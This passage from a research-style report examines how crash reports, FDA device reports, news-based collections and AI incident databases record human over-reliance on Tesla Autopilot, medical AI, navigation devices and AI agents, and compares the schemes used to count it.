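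The visibility times are more informative because they show that many of these drivers had time to act, though not what they were doing instead. The way the agency collected cases also affected the mix of crashes. Frontal crashes made up 32% of the detailed set but 13% of the later one. Changes in Tesla's software and the switch to a different source of reports could both have contributed to this difference, and the counts are not enough to separate their effects.

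### Hands on the wheel, and the last second

The agency's 2022 review examined 16 crashes into emergency or road maintenance vehicles in detail. In those with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. In all 11 crashes with further data, the car had detected hands on the wheel before impact, yet NHTSA found that no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision. Four of the 11 drivers had received no alert since they last switched Autopilot on.

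Many of these drivers had satisfied Tesla's check and still did not respond to what was in front of them, so having hands on the wheel does not show that a driver is supervising. This affects how the 25 seconds at Williston should be interpreted. Half an hour with hands off the wheel does suggest that a driver has stopped supervising. But a written account that says "the driver was holding the wheel" would sound reassuring while giving an investigator very little information.

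In the same review, the agency found that across the 16 crashes, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact" on average. The review is the source of a widely repeated claim that Autopilot gives up control just before a crash, which the website TweakTown reported under the headline *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash*. The average covers a small group of similar crashes, and the agency did not say how often this happens in Autopilot crashes generally.

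The agency's finding that Autopilot switched off just before impact means that a driver waiting for it to hand back control would have had almost no time to use that control. Anyone who checks only whether Autopilot was on at the moment of impact could also wrongly record a crash as manual driving. The agency did not say that Tesla programmed Autopilot to switch off to avoid blame. Collision warnings sounded in most of the 16 crashes, and automatic emergency braking came on in about half, so the cars were often reacting to the obstacle in other ways.

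### Which crashes reach the agency

NHTSA's main source for the later crashes was its Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. The order covers any crash in which the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so that crashes still count if the system disengaged at the last second. The original version required a report on a Level 2 crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle had to be towed, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

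A company can report only the crashes it learns about. Teslas send data to the company over the mobile network, while most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers filing claims. Tesla will therefore tend to report more crashes than a rival with the same safety record. NHTSA recognised this and did not base its case on a simple comparison of counts, but it also said the data link did not fully explain the difference between Tesla and other makers.

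Tesla's crash records are also incomplete. A car can't send data to Tesla if it has no mobile signal or if the crash breaks its antenna, and Tesla mostly receives data only when an airbag or a similar explosive-triggered device goes off. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. The agency found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of through the data link. Nobody can calculate a reliable crash rate from these reports without a full count of crashes and of the miles people drive on Autopilot.

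Drivers reported few of these crashes themselves. NHTSA learned of only 12 of the 467 through its public complaints system. Drivers do complain when the car brakes for no reason, and such complaints featured in a separate investigation that NHTSA closed after finding the hazard was low. A driver can feel unnecessary braking but may not notice a lapse of attention, and has some reason not to report one that ended in a crash.

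### The design, the recall and the Florida verdict

NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024. The agency's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that Tesla's Autopilot did much of the driving and was easy to switch on, but had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. It calls the result "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

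NHTSA's comparison of Tesla's cars with other manufacturers' gives this conclusion some support beyond the crash reports. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. Other cars that the agency tested paused their lane-centring and resumed it without the driver doing anything. NHTSA argued that Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from staying involved, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead them to expect too much of the system. These are plausible reasons for over-reliance, but the agency did not measure how much each contributed.

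Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver turned Autosteer on, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Kahn and colleagues note that the update came without training and that the instructions were easy to ignore. On the day it closed EA22-002, the agency opened a further inquiry, RQ24009, to find out whether the remedy worked. It later opened two separate investigations of Full Self-Driving, one in October 2024 over crashes in poor visibility and one in October 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights.

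In April 2019 a man driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing nearby and seriously injuring her companion. Tesla argued that the driver alone was responsible because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami weighed the driver's conduct against the car's design and assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The jury made Tesla liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

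The jury's percentages divide legal responsibility and do not measure how far over-reliance caused the crash. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars using its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. A researcher coding both kinds of record could therefore find the same driver described as the probable cause in one and as two-thirds responsible in the other, even if both give the same account of what the driver did.

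## Safety reports on medical devices and clinical software

When a medical device fails or injures someone in the United States, the report that reaches the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually comes from the device's manufacturer. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which received reports of over two million events in 2021, according to *Automating the Identification of Safety Events Involving ML-Enabled Medical Devices* (Wang, Lyell and colleagues, 2023). There are too many to investigate the way the NTSB investigated the crashes at Williston and Tempe, so researchers who want to know whether a doctor over-relied on a device often have only a few paragraphs of text to go on.

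### Who reports, and what they write

FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* describes different duties for manufacturers and health care facilities. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. Hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they do not know who the manufacturer is. They do not have to report malfunctions. Clinicians and patients can report to the FDA voluntarily.

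*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that user error counts as a possible cause of a reportable event. If a doctor accepts a wrong result and this may have contributed to a serious injury, the event therefore belongs in MAUDE. But no one has to report a user's mistake if the device was working properly and nobody was seriously harmed.

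A report consists of coded fields and a short narrative, and the manufacturer can add its own findings. The fields cover the device, the date, the type of event (death, injury or malfunction), the problems with the device and the patient, and who was operating the device. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists no field for whether the user checked the output or what other evidence the user had. The FDA removes trade secrets and some personal and medical details before publication, and warns that a report does not by itself show that the device caused the event.

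Reporters leave many fields empty. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on devices that use artificial intelligence (AI) and found that none included the location of the event. 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. This gap matters when judging over-reliance, because a patient at home may be unable to make a check expected of a cardiologist.

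### What 266 reports show about use

In 2023 David Lyell, Ying Wang, Enrico Coiera and Farah Magrabi published *More than Algorithms*, a study of MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. MAUDE does not mark such devices, so the researchers compiled a list of 508 candidates from journal articles and a radiology database, and searched MAUDE for reports from January 2015 to October 2021. They checked each device's approval documents and marketing material to confirm that it used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. Manufacturers had reported 241 of the events.

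Two of the researchers classified each event independently and then agreed on a final classification, with a third settling disputes. They assigned each event a single main cause, either a problem with the device or a problem with how someone used it. If an algorithm gave a wrong answer and a doctor accepted it, the event would probably have been classified as an algorithm error, and the doctor's part would not have been counted.

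Of the 266 events, 218 (82%) involved problems with the data going into the device, 25 (9%) involved errors by the algorithm and 18 (7%) involved problems with use. In 203 of the 218 data events, the device captured no data, often because of a mechanical or electrical fault, so the 82% figure mostly reflects broken equipment rather than problems with machine learning. A single model of mammography scanner accounted for 184 of all the events.

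Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%) and 33 of the 248 device problems (13%), so a reported use problem was 4.2 times as likely to involve harm as a reported device problem (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Use problems made up 7% of all events but 23% of the 43 harmful ones. The 7% depends heavily on the mammography scanner, which accounted for 184 events. Without those, use problems could make up as much as 22% of the remainder.

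The reporting rules probably exaggerate the difference in harm between use problems and device faults. Manufacturers have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, while harmless mistakes by users mostly go unreported, so the use problems that do reach MAUDE will tend to be the harmful ones. The ratio also rests on only ten harmful use problems. It is a good reason to read the reports of use problems closely, but it does not show that a user's mistake is four times as dangerous to a patient as a device fault.

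Few of the 18 use problems involved over-reliance. Eleven were mistakes in setting up or operating a device, such as using the wrong settings for an ultrasound scan of the heart. In the other seven, users went against the manufacturer's instructions. One of them gave a patient the insulin that a dosing program recommended but not the accompanying carbohydrate, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low. This is closer to under-reliance, since the user ignored half of the program's advice.

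Another five reports came from people who used a home electrocardiogram (ECG) device, which checks heart rhythm, during a heart attack. The device showed a normal rhythm. One person put off seeking emergency care "because of this" and believed the delay had probably caused more damage. Two others did not delay, a fourth may have, and the researchers could not tell what the fifth did.

The readings may well have been correct because, as the manufacturer pointed out, the heart's rhythm can be normal during a heart attack. The device could not detect heart attacks, and its labelling made this clear. The patient who delayed had used it for something it could not do, so this was over-reliance even though nothing had malfunctioned. It is also the clearest case in the study, because the patient explained the decision.

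The manufacturer attributed all five events to user error. Lyell and colleagues object that such responses seem to dismiss the device's contribution. NHTSA's argument about Autopilot, that a product can be defective if its design makes misuse foreseeable, could also apply here, because someone with chest pain can easily be expected to consult a heart monitor before deciding whether to call an ambulance.

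### A false negative, and what the doctor did with it

Another report concerns software that uses a CT scan to estimate how well blood flows through the heart's arteries. Lower values mean worse flow. In a patient who had recently had a heart attack, the software gave values of 0.83 and 0.92 for two arteries, which suggested no significant problem. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 for one and 0.74 for the other. The patient had more tests and an emergency procedure to open the arteries. Lyell and colleagues classified the event as an algorithm error.

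The second analysis is good evidence that the first output was wrong, but it is much harder to tell whether a doctor relied on that output. Lyell and colleagues note that the report did not describe whether the false result affected the patient's care, and their summary does not show who asked for the second analysis. The published facts fit both a commission error and human oversight working as intended. In the first case, a doctor may have read the first values, decided that the patient did not need treatment, and later learned that this was a mistake. In the second, a doctor may have doubted a reassuring result in someone who had just had a heart attack and asked for the analysis to be run again.

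A reader also cannot tell what other test results the doctor had seen. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the times of the two analyses, the name of the person who requested the second one, and the treatment notes from between them. A hospital would probably have all of this, but MAUDE has no field for it.

Babic and colleagues describe a similar report from 2019 about an analysis by the company HeartFlow. A patient with a negative result later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result was wrong. HeartFlow attributed the error to an analyst and found no fault in the software. Any doctor who accepted the result was therefore relying on the analyst as well as the software. MAUDE lists the event only as an injury.

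### Later counts of reports on AI devices

Researchers have since assembled larger sets of reports, though these mostly show how little the database records about use. Babic and colleagues collected 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, of which 594 concern two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose meter. The database lists two of the reports as deaths. Both involved users of the glucose meter, and no one thought the meter was responsible for either death. The company also attributed many of the meter's "malfunctions" to the user, including one case in which a man had used expired test strips. A researcher who sorted these reports by event type alone would therefore count some user errors as device failures.

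Babic and colleagues also point out that under-reliance can go unreported. If doctors find a triage program useless and stop looking at it, they have no reason to tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer has nothing to report to the FDA. The same would be true if the doctors were wrong about the program.

Safety reports often do not show whether AI contributed to an event. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on AI-enabled devices and classified 108 (25%) as potentially related to AI. Another 148 (35%) contained too little information to decide. Such reports are very unlikely to show whether anyone relied on the AI too much.

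The problem extends beyond the United States. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not mark which devices use AI. They tried to automate part of their search for adverse events with language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough, so they screened reports by hand and took samples.

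In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combined MAUDE reports with safety notices from European regulators for 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The records of 31 devices included usage problems, meaning that someone had not used the device as its manufacturer expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of these devices (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, devices with usage problems had about 3.3 times the risk of recall, but the estimate was very uncertain (95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.71).

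Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related problems were the most common trigger of recalls. Their data support a weaker claim, because they recorded only whether a device had ever had a usage problem, and its manufacturer may have recalled it for another reason. An earlier study of 182 AI device recalls, reported by MedTech Dive, found that diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Ren and colleagues' usage category is also very broad, so two coders can agree that a notice belongs in it without knowing whether the user trusted a wrong result or pressed the wrong button.

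### The TruDi reports

The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), published in February 2026, examines the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It compares reports to the FDA before and after 2021, when Acclarent added machine learning to the system. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were.

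Two patients who had strokes after their operations have sued, alleging that the AI in Acclarent's TruDi system contributed to their injuries. Acclarent denies this. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. It also said there was no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI.

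Integra is right about the limits of a MAUDE report. The comparison also doesn't account for how many operations used TruDi in each period. Surgeons have complained of inaccurate positions with other sinus navigation systems too. MAUDE reports on all such systems from 2018 to 2022 describe 1,857 adverse events, 427 of which concerned imprecision.

But in September 2023 Acclarent recalled the TruDi system because its screen showed the tip of one type of curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists a change in the software's design as the cause. The notice does not mention AI, however, and both patients who sued had operations in which the surgeon inflates a balloon to widen the sinus opening.

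Proving over-reliance would require showing that the surgeon had other evidence of the instrument's position and did not use it. A lawyer for one of the patients told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, the surgeon was mistaken about the position, but we don't know why. The display may have been misleading and he had no other way to tell, or he may have followed it when the anatomy in front of him suggested otherwise. The records might show which happened, but a court order keeps them from the public.

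Reuters also found 16 reports that heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of these incidents. It told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal event and that some of the other reports came from data display problems, but it would not fully explain each incident. "User confusion" could mean that a clinician misread a confusing display or that a clinician accepted a wrong result without checking it, which are different mistakes.

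### Hospital incident reports

Hospital staff also write incident reports for their own institutions and for state authorities, and these can include events that manufacturers never hear about. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, analysed 326,672 reports from Pennsylvania for a single year. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched the state's database for events involving AI and found few. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which runs the database, has identified very few reports that describe AI as a cause or contributing factor.

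The agency thinks the true number could be higher. Staff may write reports that mention neither AI nor the product's name, which a search will miss, and they may not know that the software they were using contained AI. The second possibility is a particular problem for studying over-reliance, because a nurse who mistakes a program's recommendation for a colleague's cannot report having relied on the program.

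*Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* cites a review of FDA reports in which 11% of incidents involving information technology were associated with harm or death. This figure does not show how many of the incidents began with someone accepting a wrong output.

Lyell and colleagues used a coding scheme from earlier research on health information technology in Australia, England and the United States. The scheme separates technical problems from human ones, and the team had to add a category for using a device against its instructions. No category in their results shows whether anyone checked an output. Experiments on prescribing and mammography can measure this directly.

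In one of Lyell and colleagues' radiotherapy cases, a user was planning a patient's treatment at home during the COVID-19 pandemic, on a laptop with a small screen, and apparently moved the target area by clicking on the wrong function. Nobody noticed the error during review and approval, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. The incident report mentioned no adverse consequences for the patient. Lyell and colleagues classified the event by the mistaken click, so their totals do not include the failed review. The reviewer may have compared the target with the patient's scans and missed the difference, or may have approved the plan because it looked complete.

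## Collections built from news reports: navigation errors and AI incident databases

Makers of medical devices have to report certain failures to a regulator, but there was no equivalent requirement for the navigation devices and phone maps that drivers use. For *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) checked with police in Minneapolis and Aachen, the NTSB and NHTSA, and concluded that no authoritative dataset of accidents involving these devices existed, so they built their own from news stories. Public health researchers had used the same approach to study homicide-suicides and collisions between wheelchairs and motor vehicles, which are also rare and newsworthy and have no dedicated official record.

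### Drivers who followed their navigation devices

The researchers searched LexisNexis, an archive of news articles, for English-language articles published since 2010. They refined their keywords after each search and ended with 408 articles about serious mishaps involving navigation devices. Two of them read every article, removed opinion columns that described no specific event, and kept only the more detailed article when two covered the same event. This left 158 articles, each about a different incident.

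Two coders trained in both geography and computer science then labelled each story. The main labels covered how serious the incident was, what kind it was, the weather, the road surface, whether the article mentioned distraction, whether the driver was local, and what had gone wrong with the technology. The coders left a label blank when a story lacked the information. To check how well they agreed, both coded the same 40 stories, and their kappa scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 depending on the label.

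Of the 158 incidents, 44 killed a total of 52 people and another 23 caused serious injuries. In over half, nobody died or was seriously injured. One group of skiers set off for the Alpine resort of La Plagne and arrived in Plagne, a town 715 kilometres away. The incidents included 90 crashes, 31 cases in which a vehicle got stuck or stranded, and 25 long detours. The rest involved wrong-way driving or trespassing.

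Lin and colleagues compared the crashes with a representative sample from US police reports. Vehicles hit buildings, walls, guardrails or low bridges in 42% of the crashes in the news stories, but in under 2% of those in the police sample. Selection probably explains some of this difference. Reporters are more likely to cover a lorry wedged under a bridge than a rear-end collision, and police at a rear-end collision may never learn that the driver was following a device. But the pattern is also consistent with faulty directions, since the most common type of single-vehicle crash happened on a road that was too narrow.

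Lin and colleagues also looked for the device's errors, whereas news stories about these events often quote someone who wonders how the driver could have missed the obvious. In 64 incidents, the device had missing or incorrect information about the properties of a road. The problem was the road's physical condition, such as its width or surface, in 30 of these incidents, and the clearance under a bridge in 17. If a map shows a track but doesn't record that it is unpaved, the software may treat it as a usable route. A medical student from Quebec followed such a route and spent three days stranded in snow on a logging road.

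The study reports that missing data on road characteristics contributed to over 24% of incidents. This percentage leaves out incidents for which the coders could not identify a technological cause. The identified causes add up to 120, and missing road data contributed to 30 incidents, which is 25% of 120 but only 19% of all 158. Depending on what happened in the other 38, the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 43%.

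Unclear instructions contributed to another 18 incidents. One driver reached a motorway slip road next to a railway line at night. His device told him to turn right, and he turned onto the tracks. Ten kilometres later a train destroyed the car, but he escaped by jumping out. Another driver died after a device told her to take the first left at a roundabout. She took the first road on the left, which was a motorway exit ramp, and entered it in the wrong direction. The correct turn was the first left she could legally take.

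In three other incidents, drivers followed railway tracks that ran parallel to a road, and Lin and colleagues think the display may have hidden the mistake. Navigation software compensates for small satellite errors by moving the car's displayed position to the nearest road, a technique called map matching, so a car on the tracks can appear to be on the road next to them. A driver who checked the screen would then have seen nothing wrong, as with the paper chart on the Royal Majesty.

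In many of these incidents the driver followed the device's directions, but that explains only part of what happened. Whether the driver over-relied on the device also depends on what else could have revealed the error. One woman who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". This shows that she accepted the directions, but a reader would also need to know what she could see in front of the car. For a lorry that hit a bridge, the important fact might be whether a sign gave the height. None of the study's main labels covers signs or other evidence available to the driver.

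Sometimes the device's output was correct in a narrow sense. A Canadian couple in Nevada chose their device's "shortest path" option, which led them down a poorly maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The route may well have been the shortest. If the couple over-relied on the device, it was by trusting it to give them a safe route, when the option they chose did not take safety into account. Lin and colleagues blame the lack of information that would have let the couple choose sensibly.

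Other incidents do not involve over-reliance. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of these, people were using device features they did not need at the time. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The map may have been accurate, but the driver was looking at it instead of the road. A count of "navigation device accidents" includes both this driver and the woman in the swamp.

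Among drivers the coders could identify as local or non-local, 78% were non-local. This is consistent with the idea that local knowledge helps people catch errors, but it does not show that strangers are more likely to follow a bad instruction. The coders could not tell whether the driver was local in 37% of the incidents, and people presumably use navigation devices more when they are away from home. Lin and colleagues suggest that devices should give non-local drivers simpler routes and switch off inessential features while they are driving.

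In an earlier study, Barry Brown and Eric Laurier observed people using navigation devices on ordinary journeys. Inaccurate positions and failure to adapt to intentional detours were major irritations, but neither appears in the news stories. Roads missing from the map were also a common everyday problem, yet missing or incorrect map features contributed to only five of the serious incidents. This is probably because drivers notice when a road is missing, whereas a road with missing details looks like any other on the screen, which may make that error more dangerous.

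Lin and colleagues acknowledge that newspapers probably over-represent deaths. They add that the reports may also miss some deaths, because when a driver dies alone there may be no witness to say that a device had given the directions. Nearly all the stories (97%) came from five English-speaking countries. The study is strongest on how these incidents happen, and Lin and colleagues do not use it to estimate their frequency.

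### How the AI databases admit and describe incidents

Lin and colleagues collected stories to answer one set of questions, but the AI Incident Database has collected them continuously since November 2020 for anyone to analyse. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative created and maintains the database. Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors review them. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an incident in this database is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system. A harm that might happen in future counts as an "issue", and an event that resembles an existing incident and involves the same system can count as a "variant" of it.

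The word "alleged" means that an incident can be admitted without anyone establishing that AI caused the harm. The editors combine articles about the same event into one entry, so a widely covered event counts only once. By March 2026, the database contained 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports for each. Combining reports can also help researchers studying over-reliance, because a follow-up article may explain what the person checked when the first article did not.

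Some entries, however, cover several related events because they follow journalists in grouping those events into a single story, according to Hoffmann (2025) in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The date of an entry also does not show when the event happened. The database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, but not all of them took place in those months, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. Atherton's next roundup lists another 148 added over the following three months.

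The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository has a broader scope. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Because an incident must become public, the repository would not include a chatbot's wrong figure that an accountant quietly corrected or that nobody noticed.

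Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) copied the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database on 17 June 2026 for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. The AIAAIC repository held 2,249 entries and the AI Incident Database held 1,505, with only partial overlap. Each entry summarises a case and links to the media reports behind it. Both databases use standard categories of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. Like medical device reports, these categories describe what happened to the victim but not what the user did, which is the evidence needed to identify over-reliance.

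### Three ways to count over-reliance

Researchers have used at least three schemes to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database. Their results differ so much that seeing only one would give a misleading impression of how common over-reliance is, even among reported incidents.

Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three language models the title and description of each incident, but not the articles linked to it. They told the models to count cases in which people followed AI recommendations without evaluating them, did not question outputs that turned out to be wrong, became inattentive because they trusted the automation, or used AI as the sole decision-maker when human judgement was needed. They told the models to leave out simple AI errors, privacy violations, malicious use, and biased outputs unless someone had failed to verify them. They also excluded scams whose victims did not know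 that AI had produced a voice or video.

An incident counted only if all three models flagged it, which left 147 of the 1,339 incidents, or 11%. The number of these incidents grew as AI use spread, and their share of all incidents was sustained over the decade to 2025, according to Ibrahim and colleagues.

The instructions are broader than the paper's own definition of over-reliance as a behaviour. They cover people who "trusted AI systems too much", which a model can only infer from a short description. They also cover harm that followed from a lack of human supervision, which could include cases where nobody had the job of supervising. Requiring all the models to agree reduces the count, because one negative label is enough to exclude an incident. One author checked a sample of the labels and agreed with them only moderately, so the 147 is best read as a rough count.

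Hoffmann studied more than 200 incidents from the database in detail, identified six mechanisms by which harm came about, and then tested them on a random sample of 200. Three involve an intention to do harm: systems designed for it, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional. AI failures include errors, malfunctions and bias. In failures of human oversight, a person working with a system does not notice a problem or overrule the system. In integration harm, a working system does damage because of where it is deployed. For example, a Starbucks scheduling program matched shifts to expected customer numbers and left staff with unpredictable hours.

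More than one mechanism can apply to an incident. AI failure was by far the most common, appearing in 89 of the 200 incidents (about 45%), well ahead of failures of human oversight. People may still have had a chance to catch the errors in those 89 incidents. Often someone is in a position to stop an AI failure from causing harm, and whether a coder records that person's part depends on how much the source describes and what the coder is looking for.

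Hoffmann's own examples illustrate the difficulty. COMPAS, a program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, appears under AI failures because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. But after one defendant's sentence was reduced on appeal, the judge admitted that the score had influenced the original sentence. Hoffmann also discusses at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition as AI failures, though in each, somebody presumably had to act on the match before the arrest. Hoffmann discusses crashes involving driver-assistance systems under both AI failures and failed oversight.

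Some failures of human oversight do not fit the usual picture of someone trusting a machine too much. Hoffmann's example of staff who confirmed a voice-recognition system's accusations of cheating in an English test probably does involve automation bias. A less typical example is NarxCare, a program that gives US doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Many states require them to consult it before prescribing controlled drugs, and police in some states can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licences therefore rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with a real need struggle to get pain relief.

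Over-reliance is a matter of behaviour, so a doctor who follows a wrong NarxCare score has over-relied on it. But the doctor may know that the patient needs the drug and follow the score to avoid prosecution. This is not automation bias, because the doctor has not given the score too much weight as evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues, who used models to find people who trusted AI too much, might well have left the case out. Better training in how to question the score would also do little for a doctor whose main worry is the police.

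The third scheme belongs to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A language model reads the reports attached to each incident, summarises them, and assigns the incident to a risk domain and subdomain (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). One subdomain is called "Overreliance and unsafe use".

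The AI Incident Database displays the results for 988 incidents and gives totals for the five largest domains, which together account for 948. If each incident belongs to a single domain, the other 40 (4%) fall under either socioeconomic harms or human-computer interaction, the domain that includes over-reliance. The subdomain for over-reliance and unsafe use would then contain at most 4% of these incidents.

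This subdomain does not match the usual definition of over-reliance. It includes emotional dependence on AI and inappropriate relationships with it, which may involve no wrong output. Cases in which people delegate key decisions to AI and lose control as a result fall under a separate subdomain, although giving a system a task it should not have is also a form of over-reliance. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, a TIME article, Booth (2026) reports that human-computer interaction incidents rose in 2025. These included cases in which people developed delusions while using ChatGPT.

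| Scheme | Incidents | What it counts | Labels per incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,339 | People relying on AI without adequate checks or supervision | Over-reliance: yes or no | 147 (11%) |
| Hoffmann | Random sample of 200 | Six mechanisms of harm, one of them failed human oversight | One or more | AI failure in 89 (45%), oversight failures well behind |
| AI Incident Database, MIT categories | 988 | Main type of risk, including "Overreliance and unsafe use" | Apparently one domain | At most 40 (4%) for over-reliance |

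The samples come from different dates, but the definitions probably matter more. Ibrahim and colleagues treat the case of lawyers who filed a brief with six invented cases as over-reliance. Hoffmann's scheme allows two labels for it, one for the AI's false output and one for the failure to check that output. A model using the MIT categories could reasonably label it "False or misleading information", which has 105 incidents, and the totals would then leave out the lawyers' part. A Tesla crash could likewise be counted among the 253 incidents under "Lack of capability or robustness".

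The smaller MIT figure therefore does not count a subset of the incidents in the 11%, and subtracting one figure from the other would not give a meaningful number. Someone with a romantic attachment to a chatbot may belong only in the MIT category, and the lawyers may belong only in Ibrahim and colleagues' count.

The share of incidents attributed to over-reliance also depends on how many other incidents are reported. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the malicious actors domain accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those reported in 2025. Most incidents in this domain involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These have nothing to do with whether a professional checks an AI's work, but they add to the total, so a rise in scams would lower over-reliance's share even if the number of over-reliance incidents stayed the same.

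These percentages are of little use to someone deciding whether to worry about over-reliance in a hospital or law firm without the definition behind each one. Even with the definitions, they cover only harms that reached the news. Hoffmann notes that the database cannot easily capture gradual effects, such as damage to students' learning from over-reliance on AI, because there may be no single event to report.

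### When an AI agent does more between checks

All three schemes try to assign some responsibility to the AI, the user or the organisation that deployed the system. Wang and colleagues instead asked what the person could see and do when something went wrong. They studied AI agents, which they define as systems that take in information, reason with some autonomy and act towards goals that users set. The definition covers chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot as well as programs that write and run code.

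The researchers searched both databases by product name, by the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidate incidents against the linked articles. They kept the 695 incidents, from 2016 to 2026, that involved a real agent and actual harm, and in which the problem arose between the agent and the people who used or encountered it.

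Two authors wrote short descriptions of what had broken down in 200 of these incidents and grouped similar descriptions. They revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds and arrived at twelve kinds of failure, several of which can apply to the same incident. They also coded the agent's autonomy as low if the user took part at each step, as in a chatbot conversation, and as high if the agent made decisions and acted on them while the user delegated, approved or observed. Autonomy was low in 453 incidents and high in 242.

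Three of the twelve kinds of failure are closely related to over-reliance, though none is called that. The table gives the percentage of low- or high-autonomy incidents in which each failure occurred.

| Failure | Total | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| Someone could see the failure but had no time to stop it | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
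| The user came to depend on the agent for emotional support, judgement or tasks | 54 | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

When a system has little autonomy, an undetected error usually ends up in a finished piece of work. Deloitte's report for an Australian government department, which cost A$440,000, contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. This is a fairly clear case of over-reliance, because a firm charging for expert work could have checked the references.

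At high autonomy, an agent may build further work on its mistake before anyone checks it. An agent on the website-building service Lovable wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorised people and admitted everyone else. More than 170 applications went online with the fault, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users. Like Deloitte's error, this one went undetected, but people who use an agent to build a website may not be able to read its code, so they did not have the same means of catching the error as Deloitte's staff. Counting the two cases together would obscure this difference. The fault also passed through Lovable's publishing process, where a test could have caught it.

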